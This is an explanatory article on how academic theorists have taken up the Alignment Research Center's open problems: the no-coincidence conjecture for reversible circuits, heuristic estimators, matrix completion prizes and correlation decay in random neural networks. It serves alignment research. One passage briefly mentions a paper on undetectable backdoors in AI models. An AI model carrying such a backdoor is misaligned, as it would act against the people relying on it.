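# How academic theoretical computer science has received the Alignment Research Center's open problems

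## What would count as academic theorists taking up an alignment problem?

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do with limited time, memory or communication. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Most alignment research consists of experiments on trained models. Since 2022, however, a small group called the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has turned parts of its research programme into mathematical problems and offered several of them to outside theorists. Whether those theorists took the problems up depends a good deal on what counts as taking up a problem and who counts as an outside theorist.

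ARC is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, unrelated to the ARC-AGI tests of machine reasoning. Paul Christiano founded it in 2021 and has since returned as executive director. Its researchers want to explain why a trained neural network behaves as it does, mainly because testing cannot reach rare failures. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of one in a million. The catastrophe then has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and measuring it by running the network on random inputs would need about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about three million runs in all, and multiply the results. ARC does not expect people to be able to read such explanations. Instead, an algorithm would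 take the explanation as input and return the estimate. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets: that all computational phenomena have good explanations, and that finding an explanation is not too much harder than finding the phenomenon. He thinks the first is very likely to be true and gives the second less than even odds.

### Verifiers and advice strings

To claim that an explanation exists is to claim that there is some text which, once somebody has produced it, others can check. Complexity theorists have studied claims of this shape for half a century. Their standard example is satisfiability: given a logical formula, can one set its variables to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true? Take the formula

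(x or y) and (not x or y) and (not y or z).

Setting y and z to true and x to false works. Finding such a setting may require a long search, since n variables allow 2ⁿ settings, but checking a given setting is quick. A verifier is an algorithm that does this checking. It reads the instance (here the formula) and a short advice string (here the setting), then accepts or rejects in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if it has a verifier that accepts some short advice string whenever the answer is yes and accepts none when the answer is no.

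Adding a fourth clause, (not y or not z), makes the formula unsatisfiable, because the clauses containing x force y to be true, and the other two then require z to be both true and false. This proof is short, but nobody knows a form of evidence for unsatisfiability that is always short. The class coNP contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates. "Is this formula unsatisfiable?" is one of them, because a satisfying setting proves that the answer is no. If every problem in coNP also had short certificates for "yes", NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists believe that they differ, though nobody has proved it.

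The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a blog post of February 2025, proposes a weakened form of NP = coNP. The verifier may wrongly accept some circuits as long as, for 99% of random circuits, no advice string makes it accept. If the figure were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. ARC uses "advice" for the evidence for a single instance, which complexity theorists usually call a witness or certificate. They usually reserve "advice" for a string that depends only on the input's length, so a literature search for the term will mostly find something else.

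### How theorists publish and whom they credit

A result in this field usually becomes public as a preprint, well before peer review. Many authors post to arXiv, a general server whose moderators check that papers are on topic but do not referee them. Cryptographers also have the Cryptology ePrint Archive, run by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), and complexity theorists have the Electronic Colloquium on Computational Complexity (ECCC), a report series founded in 1994. An ECCC posting has the status of a technical report, and ECCC asks for relevance to computational complexity, a clear mathematical profile and adherence to scholarly norms. The series is small enough for a specialist to follow, with its 2026 numbering having reached 254 by 15 October.

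Refereeing happens mainly at conferences, whose proceedings count for more in hiring than most journals. STOC (the ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing) and FOCS (the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science) cover the whole field and are the most prestigious. CCC (the Computational Complexity Conference) is narrower. ITCS (Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science) favours new concepts and models, and is perhaps the most likely of the four to accept a paper whose main contribution is a question.

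Theorists can get credit for a problem without using any of these outlets. By custom, they name whoever posed a problem, even if it was posed in conversation, and a good problem can make a reputation. Subhash Khot received the Nevanlinna Prize in 2014 largely for the Unique Games Conjecture, which he had posed in 2002 and which was still unproved. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, follows the custom with ARC's problems in *Theory and AI Alignment*, the write-up of a talk he gave on 29 October 2025. He credits the no-coincidence conjecture to Christiano, and a newer question about summaries of training runs to Eric Neyman of ARC, from whom he learned it.

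ECCC may reject a submission if an essential part of it seems to come from AI tools. On 4 December 2026, ARC released a conjecture about sampling together with a counterexample that an internal OpenAI model had found. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) write that they verified the counterexample in the proof checker Lean, but they explain it only through a short AI-generated summary. Under its rule, ECCC could reject that summary in its present form, even if the mathematics is sound.

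### Degrees of uptake

A problem can travel a long way without anyone solving it, so it helps to separate several kinds of uptake.

- Mention: someone who did not pose the problem names it in a talk, post or paper and does no work on it.
- Citation as motivation: a paper proves something else and gives the problem as a reason to care about the result.
- Restatement or variant: someone moves the question to a new setting, or changes its terms so that known techniques apply.
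- Partial result: a theorem about the problem itself, such as a special case, a weaker bound or a proof that one line of attack must fail.
- Resolution: a proof or refutation of the statement as posed.
- Teaching: a lecturer puts the problem into a course, a reading list or a set of exercises.

These levels run roughly from less to more involvement, except for teaching, which can happen at any stage and reflects a problem's standing in the field more than progress on it. Some cases fall between two levels. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) adapts ARC's question from circuits to neural networks and proves a theorem about which networks suit it. Aaronson says that this does not answer Christiano's question. "Variant" seems the fairer label, because the theorem concerns the outputs of random networks and leaves open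 whether any verifier exists.

Some of ARC's problems also cannot be resolved in the strict sense. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) ask for a heuristic estimator, a hypothetical algorithm that turns plausible but unproved arguments into a best estimate of some quantity. They list six properties it should have, two of which they label informal. The matching sampling principle is ARC's claim that a "mechanistic" estimate can always do at least as well as random sampling, but Hilton and colleagues acknowledge that "mechanistic" has only an informal definition. A theorist who works on either problem must first propose a precise version and then persuade ARC that it is the right one, which is a considerable deterrent in a field that rewards theorems. The no-coincidence conjecture does have a formal statement, but ARC warns that it would want to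 revise the statement if some clever verifier made it true for a trivial reason.

### Who is outside ARC?

A researcher counts here as an outside theorist if ARC neither employed nor hosted them when they did the work. Training would not distinguish outsiders, because ARC's staff include trained theorists. According to *Alignment Research Center (ARC)*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, Victor Lecomte of ARC did research in computational complexity for his Stanford doctorate. In the comments under the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a defender of the conjecture mentions a doctorate in Columbia's theory group and conversations about the conjecture with a few professors in the field.

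ARC also recruits from the departments whose interest is in question. In an early notice, *ARC is hiring theoretical researchers*, ARC explained that its work had run into concrete problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Researchers now usually join through a ten-week visiting post. According to the notice that Aaronson passed on, the post is aimed especially at graduate students and postdocs in mathematics and related fields. This recruitment makes outside interest harder to observe, because the people most likely to work on an ARC problem are also the people ARC is most likely to invite, and once they accept, their work no longer counts as outside interest.

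Shorter visits make it even harder to separate ARC's work from that of outsiders. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes a physicist's two weeks in Berkeley at the invitation of Mike Winer, a postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study with an ARC affiliation. ARC supplied small research problems suited to the visitor's background in statistical physics, and the visitor hoped to keep thinking about them afterwards. A theorem proved during the visit would count as ARC's and one proved the following month as an outsider's, even though the visit had supplied both the problem and the introduction to it. People also move between the two groups. In his October 2025 talk, Aaronson named Neekon Vafa among three researchers who had found technical issues in a paper on undetectable backdoors in AI models. By December 2026, Vafa was an author of ARC's note on sampling.

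Academics who write papers jointly with ARC are participating in its programme, but these papers are weaker evidence of independent uptake than papers without ARC authors. For example, Andrea Lincoln of Boston University co-wrote *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024).

Dunbar and Aaronson acknowledge support from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, under a grant for complexity theory with AI alignment. Aaronson describes it as three years of funding to build a group in Austin, and he has invited alignment researchers to send the group problems. By the definition, he and Dunbar are still outside ARC, and the grant doesn't affect the quality of their theorem. But it does make it less certain that the problem attracted them by its mathematical interest alone.

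The December 2026 counterexample came out of a direct collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, after ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. It resolves the conjecture, or very nearly does, but the announcement records no contribution from academic theory outside ARC.

### The problems

Any list of ARC's problems should include the 2023 matrix completion prize, because it is the closest ARC came to posing a question in the form theorists like. It concerns positive semidefinite matrices, the tables of numbers that can arise as covariances of random quantities. Suppose that P, Q, R and S each have variance 1, and that someone reports four of their six covariances: 1 for P and Q, 1 for Q and R, 1 for R and S, and −1 for S and P. Each of these values is possible by itself, but the three 1s force all four quantities to vary identically, so the covariance of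 S and P would also have to be 1. No values for the two missing entries can therefore make the matrix positive semidefinite.

*Prizes for matrix completion problems* offered $5,000 for a solution to either of two questions. One was whether an algorithm can tell, from m entries of an n × n matrix including its diagonal, if any positive semidefinite completion exists. The other was whether an algorithm can find such a completion when the known entries come from a product AAᵀ, with A given. The algorithm had to run in time roughly proportional to n times m. A proof of impossibility under a hardness assumption from the literature would also have won. ARC expected a correct solution to be about as clear as a STOC paper, and promised co-authorship if the result became a significant part of one of its papers.

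No one won the Alignment Research Center's matrix completion prize outright, but ARC announced three partial prizes of $500 in *Matrix completion prize results* on 20 December 2023. Elad Hazan received one for solving a related problem, Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos shared one for an analysis they had posted as a comment, and Shalev Ben-David received one for a reduction to a known matrix quantity, the gamma-2 norm. Hazan is a computer science professor at Princeton and Ben-David is a complexity theorist at Waterloo, so some of the money went to academics outside ARC.

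Christiano guessed in the same announcement that a weaker solution was possible but would be challenging. ARC had wanted a running time that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so that each extra digit of accuracy adds little time. In the weaker version, each extra digit multiplies the running time. Nineteen days later, Rico Angell's *Polynomial Precision Dependence Solutions to Alignment Research Center Matrix Completion Problems* (2024) presented solutions of the weaker kind. This fully counts as a partial result, but it arrived after ARC had closed the contest and had stopped expecting heuristic estimators to have the property that motivated the contest.

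The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also offered prize money for work on the sampling problem. Its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* set aside $10,000 in one phase of a public contest and $20,000 in the other for the methods that most improve ARC's understanding of how to estimate the outputs of random networks.

| Date | Problem | The question in one line | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
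| 2022 | Heuristic estimators | Can an algorithm weigh plausible but unproved arguments without accepting spurious ones? | Paper |
| 2023 | Matrix completion | Can one quickly detect or find a positive semidefinite completion of a partly known matrix? | Forum post with a $5,000 prize; three partial awards |
| Formulated 2023, published February 2025 | No-coincidence conjecture | Do circuits with a very unlikely property always have a short, checkable explanation that most random circuits lack? | Blog post |
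| 2025 | Training digest | Can a short summary of a training run replace the full record when one analyses the trained model? | Neyman told Aaronson, who included it in his October talk |
| November 2025 | Matching sampling principle | Does some mechanistic estimator always do at least as well as random sampling? | Blog post; later a public contest |
| December 2026 | Strengthened sampling conjecture | Can a mechanistic estimator always do strictly better than random sampling? | Blog post and paper, released with a counterexample |

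## What does the no-coincidence conjecture say, and what would settle it?

ARC's no-coincidence conjecture is a statement about circuits, but it grew out of a question about how mathematicians form beliefs. In *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, Timothy Gowers (2023) asks how they can be almost certain of things that nobody has proved. One of his examples is the belief that π is normal, meaning that every string of digits appears in its decimal expansion as often as it would in a random sequence. The digit 7 should make up a tenth of the digits, and the string 137 should begin at one position in a thousand. Nobody has proved this, or even ruled out that all the digits of π are 0s and 1s from some point on.

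When Gowers wrote, people had computed 62.8 trillion digits of pi without finding a pattern. His own argument is that any bias in the digits would need a reason, and almost every reason he can imagine would have produced a visible bias within the first million digits. He calls the general form of the first claim the no-coincidence principle: if an "apparently outrageous coincidence" happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it.

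Some mathematical facts look like outrageous coincidences until one learns the reason for them. For example, e^(π√163) lies within 10⁻¹² of a whole number. This is because number theory gives a series for it that begins with 640,320³ + 744, and all the remaining terms are extremely small. Mathematicians can also sometimes explain a fact without being able to prove it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) gives the example of Chebyshev's bias, the observation that primes that leave remainder 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than primes that leave remainder 1. Number theorists have a heuristic explanation for this, but when ARC wrote, the only proofs assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

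Gowers applies his principle only to statements that are natural enough, and he spends a good part of the essay on what "natural" means. ARC wanted a version that does not depend on mathematical taste. In the forum discussion of the conjecture, Jacob Hilton of ARC proposes using a statement's complexity instead. Ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance, and nobody should expect to find a reason for each. The principle applies only when coincidences occur much more often than chance predicts.

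### The statement

A circuit is an arrangement of wires and gates that turns one string of bits into another. It is reversible if every gate is one-to-one, so running the circuit backwards on the output recovers the input. The Toffoli gate, for example, flips the third of three bits if the first two are both 1, and applying it twice restores the original bits. Since different inputs give different outputs, a reversible circuit on 3n wires permutes the 2³ⁿ strings of 3n bits.

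Call an input a hit if it ends in n zeros and the circuit's output for it also ends in n zeros. A circuit C has the property P(C) if it has no hits. The Alignment Research Center conjectures that some polynomial-time verifier V, which reads a reversible circuit C and an advice string, meets two conditions:

- Whenever P(C) is true, there is an advice string that makes V accept C, and its length is at most polynomial in the size of C.
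- For 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice string makes V accept.

ARC suggests building each random circuit from n² layers. Each layer randomly divides the 3n wires among n gates, three wires to a gate, and each gate is drawn uniformly from the 8! = 40,320 one-to-one functions on three bits. For n = 10, the circuit has 30 wires, 100 layers and 1,000 gates. ARC doubts that the exact distribution matters much, as long as the circuits are deep enough to mix their inputs well.

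The set of gates matters, though. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates sends the all-zeros string to itself, because a Toffoli gate does nothing unless it receives some 1s. Every such circuit therefore has a hit, and a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy both conditions. Including all 40,320 gates avoids this problem.

### How unlikely the property is

Take n = 10. There are 2²⁰ inputs that end in ten zeros, or a little over a million. If the circuit behaved like a random permutation, each of them would have a chance of 2⁻¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, of producing an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 hits are therefore to be expected, and the chance of none at all is

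(1 − 2⁻¹⁰)^(2²⁰) ≈ e⁻¹⁰²⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

For general n the expected number of hits is 2ⁿ and the chance of none is about e^(−2ⁿ).

Circuits satisfy P more often than this because some have a structure that rules out hits. ARC's example is the circuit that flips every bit, which turns an input ending in n zeros into an output ending in n ones. The reason is easy to see from the circuit, which is a row of 3n NOT gates.

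Less tidy structures can also rule out hits. Suppose that one of the last ten wires in a 30-wire circuit never mixes with the others, so that each of the 100 gates on that wire either keeps its bit or flips it. If the number of flips is odd, an input with a 0 on that wire always comes out with a 1 there, and a hit is impossible. A random gate leaves a given wire unmixed with probability 1/35. Allowing for the odd number of flips and the ten possible wires, the chance that a random circuit has this feature is about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, some 290 orders of magnitude larger than the chance of avoiding hits by luck. This makes it reasonable to look for a structural cause in any random 30-wire circuit without hits. ARC looked for one in small reversible circuits that satisfy P and found that it was obvious on inspection.

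Because the conjecture concerns every circuit, circuits that have no hits by luck would be a problem for it. At n = 10 an enormous number of circuits should satisfy P this way, since a direct count gives about 10⁶⁴¹⁴ different circuits in ARC's distribution. But small cases can't refute the conjecture, because it limits only how the length of the advice grows with the size of the circuit. As n increases, the number of circuits grows roughly like e to the power n³ log n, while the chance of having no hits shrinks faster, like e^(−2ⁿ). At n = 16 there are about e⁶⁴²⁵⁸ circuits, each with a chance of about e⁻⁶⁵⁵³⁶, so the expected number that satisfy P by luck is about e⁻¹²⁷⁸, and it falls much further for larger n. Where Gowers appealed to naturalness, ARC relies on P being so improbable that, among all circuits of a given large size, not even one should satisfy it by luck.

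That count treats every circuit as a random permutation, but many circuits are only partly random. ARC considers a circuit that leaves the first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. The first n bits no longer affect whether an input is a hit, so there are only 2ⁿ separate chances of a hit instead of 2²ⁿ. The expected number falls to 1, and the chance of none rises to about 1/e. About 37% of such circuits therefore satisfy P, and the only explanation is the n unchanged bits and luck.

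The verifier V has to accept all of these lucky circuits. The simplest way is to accept every circuit with n untouched bits, including the other 63%, which do have hits. This is why ARC asks only that V reject 99% of random circuits. V checks whether a circuit has structure that could plausibly produce P. Unlike an ordinary proof checker, which must never accept a false statement, V may accept a circuit for which P is false.

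The difference between 99% and 100% is large because most random objects look random but a few do not. Almost every long random string of bits has between 49.9% and 50.1% zeros, but some strings have none. A verifier could therefore start by checking whether a circuit has roughly the expected proportion of each type of gate, and accept any circuit that deviates too far as possibly structured. This check would rarely accept a random circuit by mistake.

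The main doubt is whether one verifier can cover every kind of structure. Some structures, such as an unmixed wire or a block of untouched bits, are easy to describe. ARC is betting that a single formal language can give a short description of every structure that leads to P, including structures nobody has thought of. The conjecture itself requires less, since a verifier might satisfy it with advice that has no natural reading as a description of structure. ARC acknowledges that this would not serve the conjecture's purpose.

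### The versions that failed

The conjecture requires circuits to be reversible because of problems with an earlier version. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first stated it for ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and the surprising property was that the output is always 1. ARC gives two reasons for dropping that version.

Unlike random functions, most ordinary random circuits with enough layers give the same output whatever the input, because gates such as AND and OR lose information. A circuit that always outputs 1 is therefore unsurprising and needs no explanation.

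Even with a better distribution, a verifier V could have satisfied the conjecture by testing a few inputs. If random circuits did behave like random functions, V could run the circuit on seven fixed inputs and accept if every output was 1. It would accept every circuit that always outputs 1, and a random circuit with probability 1/128, which is below 1%. V would not need advice or any analysis of the circuit's structure.

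The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the property was that no input produces all zeros. A naive estimate is that 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ inputs produce all zeros. Sampling no longer helps, because finding such an input would take about 2ⁿ tries. But information loss was still a problem, because a circuit whose output hardly varies will usually miss the all-zeros string for no interesting reason.

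Reversible gates avoid this problem because they lose no information. In the final version, the question is still whether a function from 2n bits to n bits ever outputs all zeros, since an input that ends in n zeros has 2n free bits and only the last n output bits matter. But the function is now part of a permutation. Cryptographers conjecture that random reversible circuits of modest depth are pseudorandom permutations, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish them from truly random ones. ARC relies on this conjecture when it treats the circuits as random.

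Before turning to circuits, ARC tried the idea on random graphs with three groups of n vertices, where each pair of vertices from different groups is joined with probability about 1/√n. For n = 10,000, such a graph has about three million edges and a million triangles, and the triangle count has a standard deviation of only about 2,000. ARC treated a count as outrageous if it exceeded n^1.75 (here ten million) by a factor of a small power of n. A polynomial-time verifier could count the triangles itself, so ARC allowed the verifier only linear time and linear-length advice.

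The principle turned out to be true in this setting. ARC's hint for a more general case is to write the count as the trace of a product of matrices. This suggests that the advice can assign a weight to each vertex to reveal groups of vertices with far more edges between them than chance would give. The verifier then needs only one pass over the edges to confirm it. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt extended the result from triangles to polygons with more sides and to permanents, which resemble determinants but are much harder to compute. ARC concluded that none of these settings was rich enough to test the principle seriously, and moved on to circuits.

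### The link to NP and coNP

Deciding whether P(C) is true is in coNP, because a single hit is a short proof that P(C) is false. ARC shows in a footnote that the problem is also coNP-hard, so a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem in coNP.

The argument starts from an ordinary circuit D that reads n bits and outputs 1 if they satisfy some logical formula. One uses D to build a reversible circuit D′ on 3n bits, divided into blocks x, y and z of n bits each. D′ flips every bit of z if D(x) = 0 and otherwise changes nothing. Applying D′ twice restores the input, so D′ is one-to-one.

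An input can be a hit only if z is all zeros. In that case the output ends in n zeros if D(x) = 1 and in n ones if D(x) = 0. So D′ has a hit exactly when some x satisfies the formula, and P(D′) is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

In its footnote, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) mistakenly states that P(D′) is true when the formula is satisfiable, rather than unsatisfiable. Taken literally, the footnote would show that deciding P(C) is NP-hard. The error is harmless because correcting it shows that deciding P(C) is coNP-hard, as ARC asserts in the main text.

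One can check this with the three-clause formula from the earlier explanation of NP. It is true when its first variable is false and the other two are true, written 011. With n = 3, D′ therefore leaves the input 011 000 000 unchanged. Both the input and the output end in 000, so this input is a hit. Adding the fourth clause makes the formula unsatisfiable, so every input that ends in 000 produces an output that ends in 111, and P(D′) is true.

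The remaining detail is that D′ has to consist of reversible gates, whereas D does not. *Two combinatorial MA-complete problems* (2020) gives the standard remedy, which is to supply extra bits set to 0 as working space. This increases the number of gates by at most a constant factor. In this problem, only inputs that end in zeros can be hits, so those zeros can serve as the extra bits if one pads the circuit until there are enough of them. The hardness result would not surprise a specialist. Deciding whether two reversible circuits are equivalent is also coNP-complete (in coNP and coNP-hard), according to *StoqMA meets distribution testing* (2020), and *Strong equivalence of reversible circuits is coNP-complete* (2013) had already shown this for a strong form of equivalence.

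If NP = coNP, there is a verifier that accepts exactly the circuits without hits. It satisfies ARC's first condition by definition, and the second as long as at most 1% of random circuits have no hits. Provided such circuits are that rare, NP = coNP would make the conjecture true, so refuting the conjecture would prove that NP ≠ coNP and therefore that P ≠ NP. The forum post *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* points this out. It leans towards the view that the conjecture is false, and concludes that proving it false should be rather hard.

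The proviso about rarity probably holds. Hilton regards it as a very weak consequence of the belief that random reversible circuits are pseudorandom, and would abandon the conjecture if it failed, because P would then not be a coincidence. It would be enough for a random circuit to map each pair of inputs almost as independently as a random permutation would. For n = 10, the number of hits would then have a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 32, so by Chebyshev's inequality the chance of no hits would be at most about 1 in 1,000. One can also drop the proviso by requiring V to reject 99% of the circuits that have hits, a change Hilton accepts.

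ARC expects NP and coNP to differ, and its weaker conjecture could still be true if they do. But to theorists, the conjecture looks similar to NP = coNP, which their field rejects, and this puts them in an awkward position. Gowers, in the essay that inspired the conjecture, calls NP = coNP an "extraordinary consequence" and treats it as a reason to reject whatever implies it. He also uses the no-coincidence principle, on which ARC bases its conjecture, to defend the usual belief that P and NP differ.

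### Why a counterexample is hard to exhibit

A commenter on the forum copy of ARC's post argued that no one could refute the conjecture by building circuits that have no hits and concealing the reason. Refuting it with a particular family of circuits would require a proof that all of them satisfy P, and that finite proof, with small changes, could serve as the advice for every circuit in the family. ARC agreed, with the reservation that someone might show that every verifier misses some circuit without saying which.

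Neither the commenter nor ARC applies this reasoning to cryptography, where a complexity theorist would probably look first, but it works there too. Suppose a method uses random choices to build circuits without hits, then scrambles them so thoroughly that no efficient algorithm can tell them from random circuits. This would not refute the conjecture, because the random choices used to build a circuit, together with a proof that the method always produces circuits without hits, can serve as the advice string. V checks the proof, repeats the construction with the same choices and accepts if the result is the circuit it was given. It never accepts a circuit that has a hit, so it accepts at most the tiny fraction of random circuits that satisfy P.

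The conjecture differs from ordinary cryptography because the verifier in this argument does not have to find the advice. Encryption and similar techniques protect a secret from people who lack the key, but here the verifier is given the key if one exists. Refuting the conjecture would therefore require circuits without hits that remain indistinguishable from random ones even when the verifier may receive any short piece of advice. Publishing a hard-to-analyse circuit and challenging others to explain it would not settle the question.

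Proof complexity, the study of how long formal proofs must be, is another possible source of counterexamples. Its researchers use functions that stretch a short string into a longer one. Most long strings lie outside the range of such a function because there are more long strings than short ones. The claim that a particular long string b is outside the range can be written as a logical formula, and specialists conjecture that for suitable functions these formulas have no short proofs. ARC's reduction would turn these formulas into circuits that satisfy P, with no known short proof that they do.

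These circuits would not refute the conjecture by themselves either. The reduction leaves a recognisable layout, with a block of wires that is flipped or left unchanged depending on the result of a calculation. Because random circuits almost never have this layout, V could accept every circuit that does, whether or not it has hits, and still reject 99% of random circuits. Refuting the conjecture this way would require removing the layout without leaving any trace that a short hint could reveal.

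Proving the conjecture may be harder still. The Alignment Research Center thinks that if the conjecture is true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, and so can't be proved from them. The difficulty is that proving a given verifier works would require proving that no circuit of any size avoids hits by luck. The expected number of these lucky circuits at n = 16 is tiny, about e⁻¹²⁷⁸, but it isn't zero, and there may be no way to prove that something so improbable never happens.

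If a given verifier, with a given limit on the length of its advice, fails, however, it fails on circuits of some particular size, and an exhaustive search would eventually find the failure. Researchers could therefore gain confidence in a verifier as mathematicians have gained confidence in the normality of π, from a convincing heuristic argument and a long record without failures. ARC considers it realistic to find a specific verifier that probably works, even if nobody can ever prove that it does.

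### What would count as progress

ARC most wants a plausible verifier. It would be a working example of a formal language for heuristic arguments, which ARC has sought since its 2022 paper on heuristic estimators. It would be an unusual submission to a theory conference, though, because its main claim might have no proof. A theorist who wanted a theorem could instead prove that a verifier works for a restricted class of circuits.

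The class would have to be chosen carefully. If every gate only flips bits and adds them modulo 2, finding a hit means solving a system of linear equations, which a computer can do quickly without advice, so this class would be as uninformative as triangle counting. The interesting classes are those where deciding P(C) is hard but the circuits are simple enough for someone to list the ways they can avoid hits. A theorem for one of these classes would be evidence that the language ARC hopes for exists, at least in part.

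A negative result could also be partial, showing that a particular kind of verifier always fails, such as one that accepts only proofs in some fixed propositional proof system. This would leave the conjecture open, because V may use any polynomial-time test, but it would rule out one natural candidate for the language of explanations.

A full refutation would almost certainly have to be conditional, because an unconditional one would also prove that NP and coNP differ. The obvious plan is to show that every verifier misses some circuit if an assumption most theorists believe is true. The usual cryptographic assumptions are not obviously strong enough for this. They concern algorithms that receive no hints, and although they imply that P and NP differ, nobody has derived from them that NP and coNP differ.

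Jan Krajíček's *On NP ∩ coNP proof complexity generators* (2025) comes close to doing so. It considers a list of formulas, no two of which share a variable, together with a formal proof that every setting of the variables makes at least one formula true. Some formula must then be true under every setting, since otherwise one could combine the settings that falsify each formula into one that falsifies them all. An efficient program, the student, tries to find such a formula by naming a candidate. If the candidate is wrong, a teacher replies with a setting that makes it false, and the student tries again. Krajíček hypothesizes that, for some strong proof system, no efficient student always succeeds within a fixed number of attempts. The hypothesis follows if there are one-way permutations that are hard enough to invert, an assumption many cryptographers would grant.

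Krajíček proves that his hypothesis implies NP ≠ coNP, assuming that certain extensions of models of arithmetic exist. Whether they do is an open problem, so even the step from cryptography to NP ≠ coNP is incomplete. Refuting ARC's conjecture would take more than NP ≠ coNP, which guarantees only that every verifier that never accepts wrongly will fail to accept some circuit without hits. A refutation would need circuits that are hard for verifiers and also look random.

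A conditional theorem of this kind would still matter a lot to ARC, which has written that a refutation might cause it to lose faith in the explainability of neural networks and change direction. ARC would first want to know whether the idea was wrong or only its wording, although it thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. The counterexample that Hilton and colleagues released in December 2026 is to ARC's separate conjecture about sampling and does not affect this one.

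## What have researchers outside ARC proved about the conjecture?

When Aaronson wrote up his talk in December 2025, the no-coincidence conjecture was still open, but outside researchers had proved related results. Aaronson and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, worked out which random neural networks could replace ARC's reversible circuits. Glauber De Bona, a computer scientist who had left an assistant professorship for independent research, argued that any successful verifier can be made more accurate. Four researchers at Carnegie Mellon proved that random reversible circuits resemble random permutations in a precise sense, though their motivation was cryptography, not ARC's work.

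### Why random neural networks needed separate treatment

ARC wants to explain neural networks and uses reversible circuits as a stand-in for them. According to Aaronson, Christiano phrased the question in terms of circuits because random neural networks were hard to deal with. The output of a deep random network often doesn't depend on its input, which is the same problem that ruled out ordinary circuits.

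These networks have many layers. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by a table of random weights, then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each of the n results. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a network has n outputs, and count an input as a hit if it makes all of them negative. This is the counterpart of an output that ends in n zeros. If a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, its signs are effectively set by n coin flips, and the chance that all are negative is 2⁻ⁿ. For n = 10, about 1,023 of every 1,024 networks would have no hits. A verifier would have to accept all of these, so it could not also reject 99% of random networks. The conjecture would then fail, but we would learn nothing about explanations. A sensible version therefore needs networks whose outputs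 on different inputs are close to independent.

### How correlation passes through a layer

Dunbar and Aaronson track how similar two inputs remain as they pass through the network. For inputs whose entries are each 1 or −1, the correlation k is the average product of corresponding entries. It is 1 when the inputs agree everywhere and 0 when they agree on exactly half their entries.

In a wide layer with Gaussian random weights, the two inputs produce at each neuron a pair of numbers, z₁ and z₂, that behave almost like Gaussian variables with correlation k. With the weights scaled to keep the variance at 1, the correlation after the next layer is

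C(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where σ is the activation function and E denotes an average. Applying C once per layer gives the correlation at any depth, so the question about random networks becomes a question about repeating a function of one variable.

To understand C, the paper writes σ as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z. They are useful here because of how they behave on correlated Gaussians. The average product of two different Hermite polynomials, one evaluated at z₁ and the other at z₂, is zero, while the average product of the j-th with itself is j! kʲ. If σ(z) = a₀ + a₁z + a₂(z² − 1) + a₃(z³ − 3z) + …, the cross terms vanish and

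C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + 2a₂²k² + 6a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + 2a₂² + 6a₃² + …).

Most of the theorem follows from this formula. The number a₀ is the average of σ over a standard Gaussian, and C(0) is zero exactly when a₀ is zero. If a₀ is not zero, two uncorrelated inputs become correlated after one layer, so the correlation cannot converge to 0.

Suppose a₀ is zero and σ is not linear. Each coefficient in the formula is a square times a positive number, so the graph of C bends upwards between k = 0 and k = 1. Since it starts at 0 and ends at 1, it lies below the straight line between those points, so every layer reduces a correlation between 0 and 1. By the same bound, negative correlations other than −1 shrink in magnitude. Near zero, each layer multiplies the correlation by about a₁² / E[σ(z)²], which is less than 1, so the correlation decays exponentially in the number of layers.

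Linear activations must be excluded because for σ(z) = az the formula gives C(k) = k, so the network preserves all correlations at every layer. With an added constant b, each layer multiplies the distance between k and 1 by a²/(a² + b²), so the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1.

The theorem is that a wide random network has nearly independent outputs exactly when its activation function is nonlinear and averages to zero over Gaussian inputs. Tanh qualifies because its positive and negative values cancel. ReLU and GeLU, a smoother variant of ReLU, qualify only after one subtracts the right constant.

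### ReLU with and without the shift

The average of ReLU over a standard Gaussian is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and the average of its square is 1/2. Therefore

C(0) = (1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32.

Two inputs that start with no correlation have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three and 0.68 after four. After 100 layers it is above 0.99.

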